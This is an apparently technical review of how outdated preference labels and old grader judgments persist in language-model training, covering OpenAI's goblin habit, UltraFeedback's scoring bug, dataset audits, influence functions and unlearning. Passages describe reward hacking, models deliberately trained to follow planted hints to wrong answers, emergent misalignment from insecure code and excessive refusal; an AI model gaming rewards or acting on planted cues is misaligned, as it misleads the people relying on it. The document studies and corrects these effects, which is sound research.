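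Reusing a model's outputs as training data can amplify such a habit. Developers often save answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then writes more answers that mention goblins, and fine-tuning on its own answers makes such mentions even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

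### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. About a third of the earlier mentions had come from answers without the Nerdy prompt, so about a third would have remained if the earlier shares still applied. The company also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

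Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the words but does not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

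The published facts fit several explanations for GPT-5.5's habit. The Nerdy reward may still have been active during part of its training, in which case some of the scores behind the habit weren't outdated when the model learned from them. The SFT data also gave the model examples of the words to imitate. And if OpenAI started from an earlier model's weights, GPT-5.5 could have had the habit from the beginning. OpenAI reported no comparison in which it removed only the reward or only the examples, so the contribution of each is unknown.

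The increase over GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that something was still reinforcing the habit, because a habit that a model only inherits would probably stay level or fade while it trains on other things. The fine-tuning data contained the words explicitly, so there is no need to invoke subliminal learning.

The evidence is better for the spread from Nerdy answers to other answers within a training run, because OpenAI tracked the rates in both during training. Even here, it published no comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

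This habit was also unusually easy to trace, because a program can count mentions of goblins more easily than it can measure a tendency to flatter users or refuse harmless requests. Even so, about four months passed between the first measurements and the personality's retirement.

### How developers refresh their data

Developers usually keep preference data current by collecting more of it at regular intervals. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open language models, describes weekly batches in which people compared pairs of answers. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round, it gathered comparisons of answers from the latest models to keep the reward model's coverage up to date. Meta added these to the older judgments, which stayed in its training data.

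Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, alongside about 1.4 million that it collected itself. The public comparisons involved other models' answers or human writing, and the people who made them had followed different guidelines, or none. Meta first used this data to get started, then kept it because it saw no harm from it and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta limited the public data's influence on the final helpfulness reward model by making its own helpfulness data about half of the training mix and sampling the rest from all the other data.

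When Meta knew that two standards differed, it mostly kept them separate. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. Few developers do the same for labels collected under successive versions of one guideline, though the problem is similar.

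Meta used rejection sampling in every round, and through RLHF-V3 it trained each version only on answers from the version before it. Some abilities then declined. For example, RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds. Meta says this brought considerable improvement but gives no figures.

This fits the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, in which old data helped as long as the standard stayed the same. Meta scored answers with its best reward model at the time, but it is unclear from its description whether it rescored older answers before reusing them. If it didn't, reward models it had since replaced helped choose the training data for later rounds. The smaller Llama 2 chat models learned from the largest one's selected answers, so they would have picked up the same preferences.

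For Llama 3, Meta generated new answers in each round. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and used the reward model to select the best. The answers usually came from the best model of the previous round, or sometimes from the version that was best at a particular skill. Generating new answers removes old scores, but the model writing them still has tendencies it learned in earlier rounds.

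Repeated rounds of preference training have become standard practice. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert counted four rounds for Nvidia's Nemotron, five for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1. He thinks the reasons are mostly practical, since annotation companies deliver data in batches and small training runs reveal problems early. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, he notes that reports on early versions of Claude also describe several stages of training.

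The same chapter describes a typical contract for human preference data, in which the annotation company delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. The first weeks are used to calibrate the instructions, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of these batches because of quality problems. In effect, this removes many judgments made under the earliest versions of the guidelines. Discarding data is expensive, however, and Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

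Lambert also reports that when he worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, his team tried to transfer preference data collected for one model to another, but it didn't work. The attempt involved a small paid contract. Interconnects gives no numbers or explanation, so the cause could have been the amount of data, its quality or a mismatch between the models. The failure adds a practical example to the earlier finding that responses from other models help some models much more than others.

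Less is known about the newest systems. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The proportion of human to AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown. OpenAI's goblin account confirms that a later model's fine-tuning data included answers from reinforcement learning, but does not give the number.

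### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

Public datasets show more clearly what happens after someone finds a mistake. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset of the same name, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and also wrote a critique with an overall score.

Argilla, a data annotation company, found that the critiques and overall scores in UltraFeedback sometimes contradicted each other. When it sorted the preferred answers by score, some with the highest score of 10 had very negative critiques. It soon found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the search to about 2,000 suspect examples. It reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and told the Hugging Face team that had used the same scores to train Zephyr, a popular open model.

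While work on a fix continued, Argilla built a new version of the dataset that ignored the overall scores and preferred the answer with the highest average of the four ratings. This changed the preferred answer in about half of the cases. The bug can explain only a small part of the change, since it affected 2,000 examples, equal to about 3% of the number of prompts. Most of the change came from replacing the judge's overall scores with the average of the same judge's ratings. Switching from one reasonable scoring rule to another can therefore make far more labels outdated than fixing a bug does.

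The change had surprisingly little effect on the trained model. Argilla used Zephyr's training recipe with the new dataset to make a model called Notus:

| Test | Zephyr (overall scores) | Notus (average ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic measures | 52.15 | 52.89 |

Perhaps the two scoring rules mostly disagreed about answers of similar quality. The tests were also broad, so they could have missed a change in one behavior. One of the academic tests, TruthfulQA, shares prompts with UltraFeedback, so its results are unreliable for both models.

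Different versions of the dataset then remained in use at the same time. *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (2024) used Argilla's cleaned copy. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used the copy Hugging Face made for Zephyr, in which the answer with the highest overall score is labeled as preferred. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of training with unreliable labels, used the same copy and kept its labels unchanged.

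It is uncertain whether the two more recent papers trained on the faulty scores, because a host can correct a dataset without renaming it. *PLC-DPO* also deliberately swapped up to 30% of the labels to test its method. Its 0% noise setting has no added errors, but the original labels may still contain some.

Relabeling only partly avoids the question of which copy is correct. Sun and colleagues relabeled UltraFeedback's pairs with PairRM for *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, but each pair consisted of the answer GPT-4 had scored highest and one of the other three, chosen at random. The old scores therefore still affected which answers PairRM compared.

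### Audits of reused datasets

Several audits have checked widely used preference datasets by having a second judge compare the same answers. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, used reward models to rescore 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five DPO datasets. *RLTHF* (2025) covered TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) also examined HH-RLHF.

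| Dataset | Second judge | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 500 pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| UltraFeedback, same pairs | ArmoRM, overall score | 74.6% |
| UltraFeedback, same pairs | ArmoRM, safety score | 45.2% |
| TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer | FsfairX, a general reward model | 70–80% each |
| HH-RLHF (*RLTHF*) | A model's preferences | 75% |
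| TL;DR (*RLTHF*) | A model's preferences | 80% |
| HH-RLHF, test pairs (Song and colleagues) | Three open language models | about 63% |

Many pairs contain two answers of similar quality, on which careful judges can disagree, so these figures don't mean that 20% to 40% of the labels are wrong. Meta's helpfulness reward model, for example, agreed with Meta's annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they considered one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. The model had trained on labels from the same project, so even a shared standard can leave a lot of disagreement.

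UltraFeedback's safety score shows that the standard still matters. A developer who wanted helpful answers could keep most of the labels, but they would be slightly worse than coin flips for a developer who put safety first. *Helpful or Safe?* concludes that the labels reflect a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. If a developer changed that tradeoff, many of the labels would become outdated, even if each was a fair judgment when GPT-4 made it.

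Changing labels to match a second judge has improved results in some cases. *RLTHF* flipped the labels that its model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. Models trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. This suggests that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong, though *RLTHF* didn't check each flip by hand.

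Djuhera and colleagues removed pairs instead. Their first filter kept pairs with good prompts in which the reward model also scored the preferred answer higher. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the filtered set barely beat TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, averaging 54.2 against 54.0 on 14 benchmarks. Results for following instructions and for programming got worse. Adding back 20,000 pairs in math, programming and other underrepresented areas raised the average to 56.0. The first filter had evidently removed too many useful examples.

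The audit also found substantial overlap between TuluDPO and UltraFeedback. A developer who stopped using UltraFeedback because of its labels could therefore still train on some of the same data by using TuluDPO.

Song and colleagues searched HH-RLHF for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs. They measured how likely a language model was to predict each label with and without first seeing a similar labeled pair. They flagged about 5% of the 160,800 training pairs, either because the similar pairs made the label much less likely or because the label was already unlikely without them. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

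This process identified 3,873 flawed pairs, including some in which annotators had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Gemini identified the flagged pair as the problem in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for pairs chosen at random. If the 14.9% rate held for the whole dataset, about 24,000 labels would be faulty. But this estimate depends heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues had three language models check flagged test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them.

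Repairing the training data helped only a little. The researchers reversed the labels on 2,890 pairs and deleted 974 others, about 2.4% of the data, then trained a new model with DPO. Its accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. On the 142 test pairs whose labels they had reversed, accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points, or two pairs. A separate model, trained with nearly all the flagged pairs deleted and none repaired, gained 3.5 points on the same test pairs, or five pairs. Additional runs that continued from a shared checkpoint with the repaired data did show a consistent improvement on the reversed pairs.

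The effect was small partly because the faulty labels had little influence on the model. After training on the original data, the model ranked the recorded choice higher in only 41% of the flawed pairs, because it had learned the opposite preference from the rest of the dataset. Judgments from an old version of the objective would often agree with each other, so similar pairs would reinforce them instead of outweighing them. If an old standard had produced every label, this method might find no contradictions.

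*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in original preference labels also reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of the same item. On the 191 HH-RLHF test pairs that Gemini confirmed as faulty, the three open models in the table disagreed with the recorded label 73–83% of the time. A benchmark with such labels penalizes a model for giving the better answer. If the test labels come from the same old version of the objective as the training data, high accuracy can even be a sign that the model has learned the outdated judgments.

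### When safety guidelines change

Most of these audits looked for mistakes, but a label can also become wrong because the rules change. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how human safety data at OpenAI can become outdated as guidelines change in response to more capable models or new patterns of use. Unclear guidelines can have a similar effect. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such labels often means paying people to judge the data again.

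Suppose a guideline first calls for a brief refusal to a certain kind of request, and a revision calls for an empathetic refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings. Annotators following the old guideline ranked the brief refusal first. A reward model trained on their labels would continue to score brief refusals higher until the developer collected enough new comparisons.

OpenAI's alternative keeps the safety rules out of the stored preferences. The researchers split a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the training program adds a weighted sum of these and related features to an ordinary reward model's score:

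$$R_{\mathrm{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The reward model $r$ learns only from helpfulness comparisons on prompts without potentially unsafe requests, so most of its labels remain valid when the safety policy changes. The developer then revises the rules and grading prompts, generates new example answers whose correct ranking follows from the rules, and fits the weights again. The researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to tune the grading prompts.

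In the experiments, this approach scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety data. A baseline that used only helpfulness data scored 95.8, so much of the gap arose because the model trained on human data refused too often. The grader's quality also mattered a great deal. The largest grading model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. The experiments used a fixed example policy, so they don't show how completely a model adapts after a revision.

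Rubrics like those of Shao and colleagues apply a similar idea beyond safety, since a developer can change the criteria without relabeling a large dataset. But this makes only the grader easier to update. OpenAI could remove the reward that favored goblins, though many answers containing them were already in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

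## Methods for detecting and removing the influence of old judgments

A developer can look for old judgments in the training data or for their effects in the trained policy. The data is the easier place to start, as long as someone recorded which version of the grader gave each judgment.

### Version records and rescoring

A useful record identifies everything that can change a judgment. For a reward model, this means the exact weights. For a language-model judge, it also includes the rubric, the rest of the prompt and the sampling settings. For human labelers, it means the edition of the guidelines. A model's name isn't enough, because it may stay the same after an update. The record should also include which policy wrote each answer and which grader selected it. Such records are an untested proposal, but they make nearly every remedy easier to apply.

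Version records show which judgments are old but not how many of them the current grader would change. To estimate this, the developer can score a random sample of old pairs with the current grader and count the reversals. The audits of public datasets in the previous section used the same method with an outside judge. Suppose the current grader reverses 48 of 400 pairs, or 12%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88/400}$, about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 15%.

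The average reversal rate can hide a problem that affects only one subject. A subject that makes up 1% of the data contributes about four pairs to a sample of 400, which is too few for a useful estimate. The developer can instead draw a fixed number of pairs for each subject and grader version. If 100 pairs on one subject show no reversals, the true rate is probably below 3%.

Some reversals come from inconsistency within a single version. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a procedure that rewords two answers without changing their meaning until a reward model reverses its preference. Another test adds a warning to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. The procedure searches for wording that causes reversals, so it doesn't show how often ordinary differences in wording cause them. People are inconsistent too. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025),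 researchers questioned participants over several sessions, and models of the participants' preferences made significantly more errors for those whose responses were unstable.

The developer can estimate this noise by having the old version judge the sample again. Let $s$ be the share of its own judgments that a version reverses, and $d$ the share of pairs on which the two versions really disagree. If both versions are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the expected share of reversals is

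$$d(1-s) + (1-d)s$$

With 12% reversals and $s = 5\%$, $d$ is about 8%. A reward model normally gives identical text the same score every time, so a developer using one as the grader would have to repeat the test with reworded answers.

Even a real disagreement between versions doesn't show which one is right. To find out, the developer can ask people to judge the 48 reversed pairs without telling them which version preferred which answer. If they side with the current version on 36 of the pairs, that is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61 to 85%. These people must apply the standard the developer wants now, because otherwise their verdicts will only add a third standard.

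### Finding conflicting labels with influence functions

Rescoring isn't possible if the current standard exists only as a small set of expert labels. Influence functions can search a large dataset for labels that conflict with such a set. They estimate how the loss on a chosen test set would change if one training label had slightly more weight:

$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i)$$

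Here $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on label $d_i$, $L_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the loss on the test set, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means the label makes the model worse on the test set.

For example, suppose a reward model has one parameter, the bonus for a long answer, and every pair contains one long and one short answer. If half the training labels favor the long answer and half favor the short one, the fitted bonus is zero. The gradient is $-0.5$ for a label that favors the long answer and $+0.5$ for one that favors the short answer, and $H$ is 0.25. If the test set is a single pair whose label favors the short answer, each training label that favors the long answer has an influence of $+1$, and each that favors the short answer has an influence of $-1$.

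A language model has too many parameters to compute $H^{-1}$ exactly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds.

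Researchers tested influence functions on 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, and in another, 4.17% to favor flattering ones. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and ranked the labels by influence. A randomly chosen reversed label ranked above a randomly chosen unchanged one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for other statistical methods. Influence functions also caught more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms.

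These rates are useful for deciding what to check, but too low for automatic deletion. If the influence scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 80% of the length-biased labels would also flag about 36% of the others, and only about one flagged label in seven would be biased. The same caution applies to the original labels in HH-RLHF. People found 47 errors among the 100 labels ranked most harmful, compared with 13 among 100 random ones, but judged 38 of the top 100 correct.

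Min and colleagues also ran an experiment that more closely resembles a revised guideline. A simulated expert and a simulated non-expert rated answers on the same four qualities but weighted them differently, and the expert's weight for verbosity was negative. The researchers used influence functions and 432 pairs labeled by the expert to identify which of the non-expert's 8,218 labels helped or hurt. Adjusting the non-expert's weights accordingly raised label accuracy by 15.8%, but raised the resulting reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Two simpler methods lowered both label accuracy and reward model accuracy.

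The results depend heavily on the test set. As few as 50 pairs were enough when they came from the same source as the training data, but a test set from another dataset reduced the 80% figure to 62%. One proposal for finding outdated judgments is to build the test set from pairs on which the old and current standards disagree. If the two versions are very similar, such pairs will be hard to find, and the method will mostly detect ordinary labeling errors.

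The experiments also don't trace a label's effect beyond the reward model to a policy. Evidence for language models more generally is weaker. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly across various tasks and suggested that earlier successes depended on the cases researchers had chosen. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that tests on pre-training data haven't verified whether high-scoring examples have the property that supposedly explains the behavior.

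### Comparing the policy with archived graders

If the suspect data is gone, the policy itself may still show which objective shaped it. Rearranging the closed form for KL-penalized training gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, this constant cancels, and the difference between the left sides equals the score gap that the policy has learned. A developer with access to both models can calculate it directly.

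*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) recovers the reward using only samples from the trained model and the initial one. For each prompt, the method mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the initial model. A separate network then learns to pick out the trained model's answer, and to do this well it must give higher scores to answers that training made more likely. The paper tests the method on three kinds of reward hacking, including a bias toward long answers. The recovered reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher in every configuration. Policies trained on the recovered rewards performed about as well as the original policies, with win rates within 2% of 50%.

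Comparing a recovered reward with archived graders is a further step, and it is a proposal without a published test. The developer would collect pairs of answers on which the archived versions disagree, then fit the policy's learned preferences as a weighted sum of their score gaps:

$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \approx \sum_k c_k\, \Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is version $k$'s score gap for a pair, and $c_k$ is that version's weight. If each round of training used the previous policy as its reference and reached its optimum, the theory of repeated training predicts $c_k = 1/\beta_k$. A clearly positive weight for a replaced version would therefore suggest that its judgments still influence the current policy.

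This comparison becomes less precise when the versions are too similar. If the score gaps of two versions have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each fitted weight is $1/(1-0.95^2)$, or about 10 times what it would be for uncorrelated versions. The developer then needs about 10 times as many pairs for the same precision, or about 50 times as many if the correlation is 0.99.

More pairs don't correct systematic errors in the recovered reward. If two versions of the objective have a correlation of 0.95, and the recovered reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the version that trained the policy, then its correlation with the other version is 0.85, provided its errors are unrelated to either version. These values are close enough that a small bias in the recovery could make the correlation with the wrong version higher.

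Several different rewards can also explain the same policy, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) found this problem with another recovery method. Even a close match between the recovered reward and an old grader doesn't prove that the grader caused the behavior, because the model could have learned the same preference from example answers in its fine-tuning data. Repeating the comparison on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the grader was used would help rule this out. A developer who already suspects a particular habit can run a simpler check, like OpenAI's comparison of reward scores for outputs with and without the word "goblin".

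### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to measure the effect of old judgments is to train one copy of the model with them and another without. Removing them makes the training set smaller, so a third copy should be trained without the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Each version needs several runs because results vary by chance. For instance, the gain of five test pairs that Song and colleagues got by deleting flagged data could be due to chance.

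Such comparisons take a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used retraining to validate influence functions. The validation took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on one GPU.

Retraining two copies of a model, one with the old judgments and one without, fails as a test if their shared starting checkpoint has already learned from those judgments. The optimizer can also carry over some of the influence, because common optimizers use a running average of recent gradients in each update. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) shows that this average can hold an earlier data source's influence even when the model's outputs show no sign of it, and that later updates without that source can release it. If the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, a common setting, the old gradients contribute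 the equivalent of about nine full updates after the data changes. Starting with a fresh optimizer avoids this.

### What each remedy reaches

A developer who finds an effect can reduce it in several ways, but most of them change only one of the places where old judgments persist.

| Remedy | Stored scores and labels | Text shaped by old graders | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | replaces them | no effect | no effect |
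| Dropping old data | removes them | removes it | no effect |
| Discounting old data | weakens them | weakens it | no effect |
| Regenerating and rescoring answers | replaces them | replaces it with the current policy's text | no effect |
| Filtering | removes what the filter recognizes | removes visible signs | no effect |
| Restarting from an earlier checkpoint | no effect | no effect | removes what the model learned after the checkpoint |
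| Unlearning | no effect | no effect | reduces the behavior, perhaps only on the surface |

The last column covers what the model has already learned. Further training on better data can still change the weights, but how completely it does so is a separate question.

Relabeling old data with the current reward model, as in PEBBLE, suits a replay buffer. If the objective drifts gradually, it is more suitable to give older judgments less weight, as in NS-DPO. Regenerated answers can still contain habits learned from the old judgments, and filtered answers can still carry hidden traits.

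Restarting training from an earlier checkpoint removes old learning from the weights most reliably, but only if the checkpoint is early enough. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the values a model expressed after supervised fine-tuning stayed largely the same through later preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with all three algorithms tested. If the fine-tuning examples came from an older model, restarting just after that stage probably keeps most of what those examples taught. The model will also relearn the same habits if the old data is reused unchanged, so the simplest complete remedy is to relabel or drop that data and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it.

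### The cost of rescoring and regeneration

The computing time needed depends mainly on the sizes of the grader and the policy. Suppose a store holds 400,000 answers, four for each of 100,000 prompts, with 300 tokens per prompt and 700 per answer. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Assume that a processor can perform up to $10^{15}$ operations per second and reaches 40% of this speed when the model reads but only 10% when it writes, because the model must write one token at a time.

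| Task | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Rescore all answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 4.4 |
| Write new answers with a 70-billion-parameter policy | 112 |
| Rescore all answers with a 70-billion-parameter judge that writes 700 tokens of reasoning about each | 148 |

Regenerated answers also need to be scored, so regeneration takes 116 processor-hours in total with the small reward model, 26 times as much as rescoring, and 260 with the large judge, less than twice as much as rescoring. The gap is wider for agents, because new episodes also require running programs or searching the web, whereas rescoring only requires a transcript. These figures are illustrative, and real systems vary widely.

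Dropping or discounting old data takes almost no computing. Restarting means repeating all the training since the checkpoint, which for a large model probably takes much more computing than either option in the table.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on those examples. It has a serious weakness for preference labels, because its push gets stronger even after the preference has reversed. Let $z = \beta[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ be the model's learned preference for the recorded winner. Ascent lowers $z$ with a strength of $\sigma(-z)$, which grows from 0.12 at $z = 2$ to 0.88 at $z = -2$. Ordinary training on the reversed label has a strength of $\sigma(z)$, which falls from 0.88 to 0.12 over the same range. If the developer knows the current label, training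 on it should be safer than unlearning the old one, although this follows from the formulas and not from an experiment.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, studied what happens when a model unlearns examples of unwanted answers. They drew 150 random groups of 32 such examples from three datasets and had Llama 2 unlearn each group separately. Alignment improved for some groups and got worse for others. They derive an approximation for the effect of one example:

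$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\, \nabla_\theta J^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_{\mathrm{unlearn}}$$

where $J$ is the model's expected reward, $\omega$ is the weight on the example, and $\ell_{\mathrm{unlearn}}$ is the loss that training minimizes to unlearn it. Unlearning helps only if a step that lowers this loss also raises $J$. Their method, U2A, chooses and weights the examples accordingly, and they report that it was effective on several models and datasets.

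Outdated preferences are a harder case. The examples in these experiments were bad answers, but an old grader may have ranked two good answers in the wrong order, so unlearning the recorded winner could remove something useful. *TrajDeleter* (2024) raises a similar problem for agents that learn from stored experience. Its method makes an agent perform worse in situations linked to the deleted experience while preserving performance elsewhere, and includes a separate test of whether the agent has forgotten. But after correcting a reward, a developer usually wants the agent to act differently in those situations rather than perform worse.

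He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared unlearning with other ways of removing a known behavior. They first trained two open models to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. After this training, hints changed 70.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers to the planted ones, and 71.9% of Qwen3-4B's.

Gradient ascent did poorly on both models. It reduced the rate of the old behavior only to 44.7% in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. A low rate can therefore mean that the model has stopped working, so a developer also has to test its abilities.

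The researchers' own method saves wrong answers from the misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points, and has the policy in training continue from there. The policy receives a high reward if it recovers and reaches the right answer. This gives developers a reason to keep old answers even after removing them from ordinary training. The next table shows how often hints still changed GPT-OSS-20B's answers after each treatment, and again after further training.

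| Method | After removal | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of the old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| Recovery from old answers | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Even unrelated training brought some of the behavior back, as the middle column shows. The recovery method lasted best here, but on Qwen3-4B simple fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 examples of the old behavior. GRPO without prior fine-tuning failed completely on Qwen3-4B, leaving a rate of 74.8%, because the model produced too few good answers for the reward to reinforce. Correcting the grader could fail in the same way if the policy almost never produces anything but the old behavior.

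He and colleagues also tried to correct a version of GPT-OSS-20B that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning on safe answers reduced the share of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but another 18,000 insecure examples raised it to 14.8%. With the recovery method, it stayed below 2%. The models learned both behaviors by imitating examples, so the results apply more directly to training on text from old models than to training on scores from an old grader.

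Unlearning can last if later training doesn't target the same behavior. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one behavior also brought out a second, untargeted one. When the researchers lowered the probability of 1,000 example answers showing the second behavior before fine-tuning, it appeared in 0% of answers.

A behavior can disappear from a model's outputs while the information behind it stays in the weights. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers edited a model so that it stopped revealing a memorized secret. The secret stayed hidden during training on unrelated text from the same field, but training directly on the secret brought it back within one to three steps. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) detected the secret perfectly throughout.

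### Does later training erase old behavior?

Most developers just continue training with the new grader rather than making the model unlearn old judgments. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested how this affects preferences learned earlier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using the model from the first stage as the reference for the second. The table shows how often the model favored the preferred answer more strongly than the initial model did. The initial model scores 50% by definition.

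| Earlier objective | Later objective | Earlier objective, before later training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |

The earlier preference always remained above 50%, and in the last row it became slightly stronger. Training for coherence reduced the model's average preference margin for verbose answers by only 6.7%, which is especially relevant to the example of a length-biased grader. The small reduction fits the theory of repeated training, in which an old reward keeps its full effect wherever the new one scores answers equally.

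The researchers found that updates for the later objective were nearly at right angles to those for the earlier one, so the later training mostly neither reinforced nor reversed the earlier training. They compared updates only in the LoRA weights, and they tested preferences between fixed answers instead of newly generated text. The experiment also replaced one objective with a different one, whereas a developer correcting a length bias would train directly against part of the old objective, which should remove more of it.

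Training a model on examples that contradict old judgments can reduce their influence very quickly. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline slowed as the models approached their behavior before fine-tuning. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

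They call this tendency elasticity. Their theorem describes a model trained on a large dataset $D_1$, a small one $D_2$ and an even smaller disturbance $D_3$. If $\gamma_i$ measures how poorly the model compresses $D_i$, which is closely related to its training loss, then adding more of the disturbance has the effect

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

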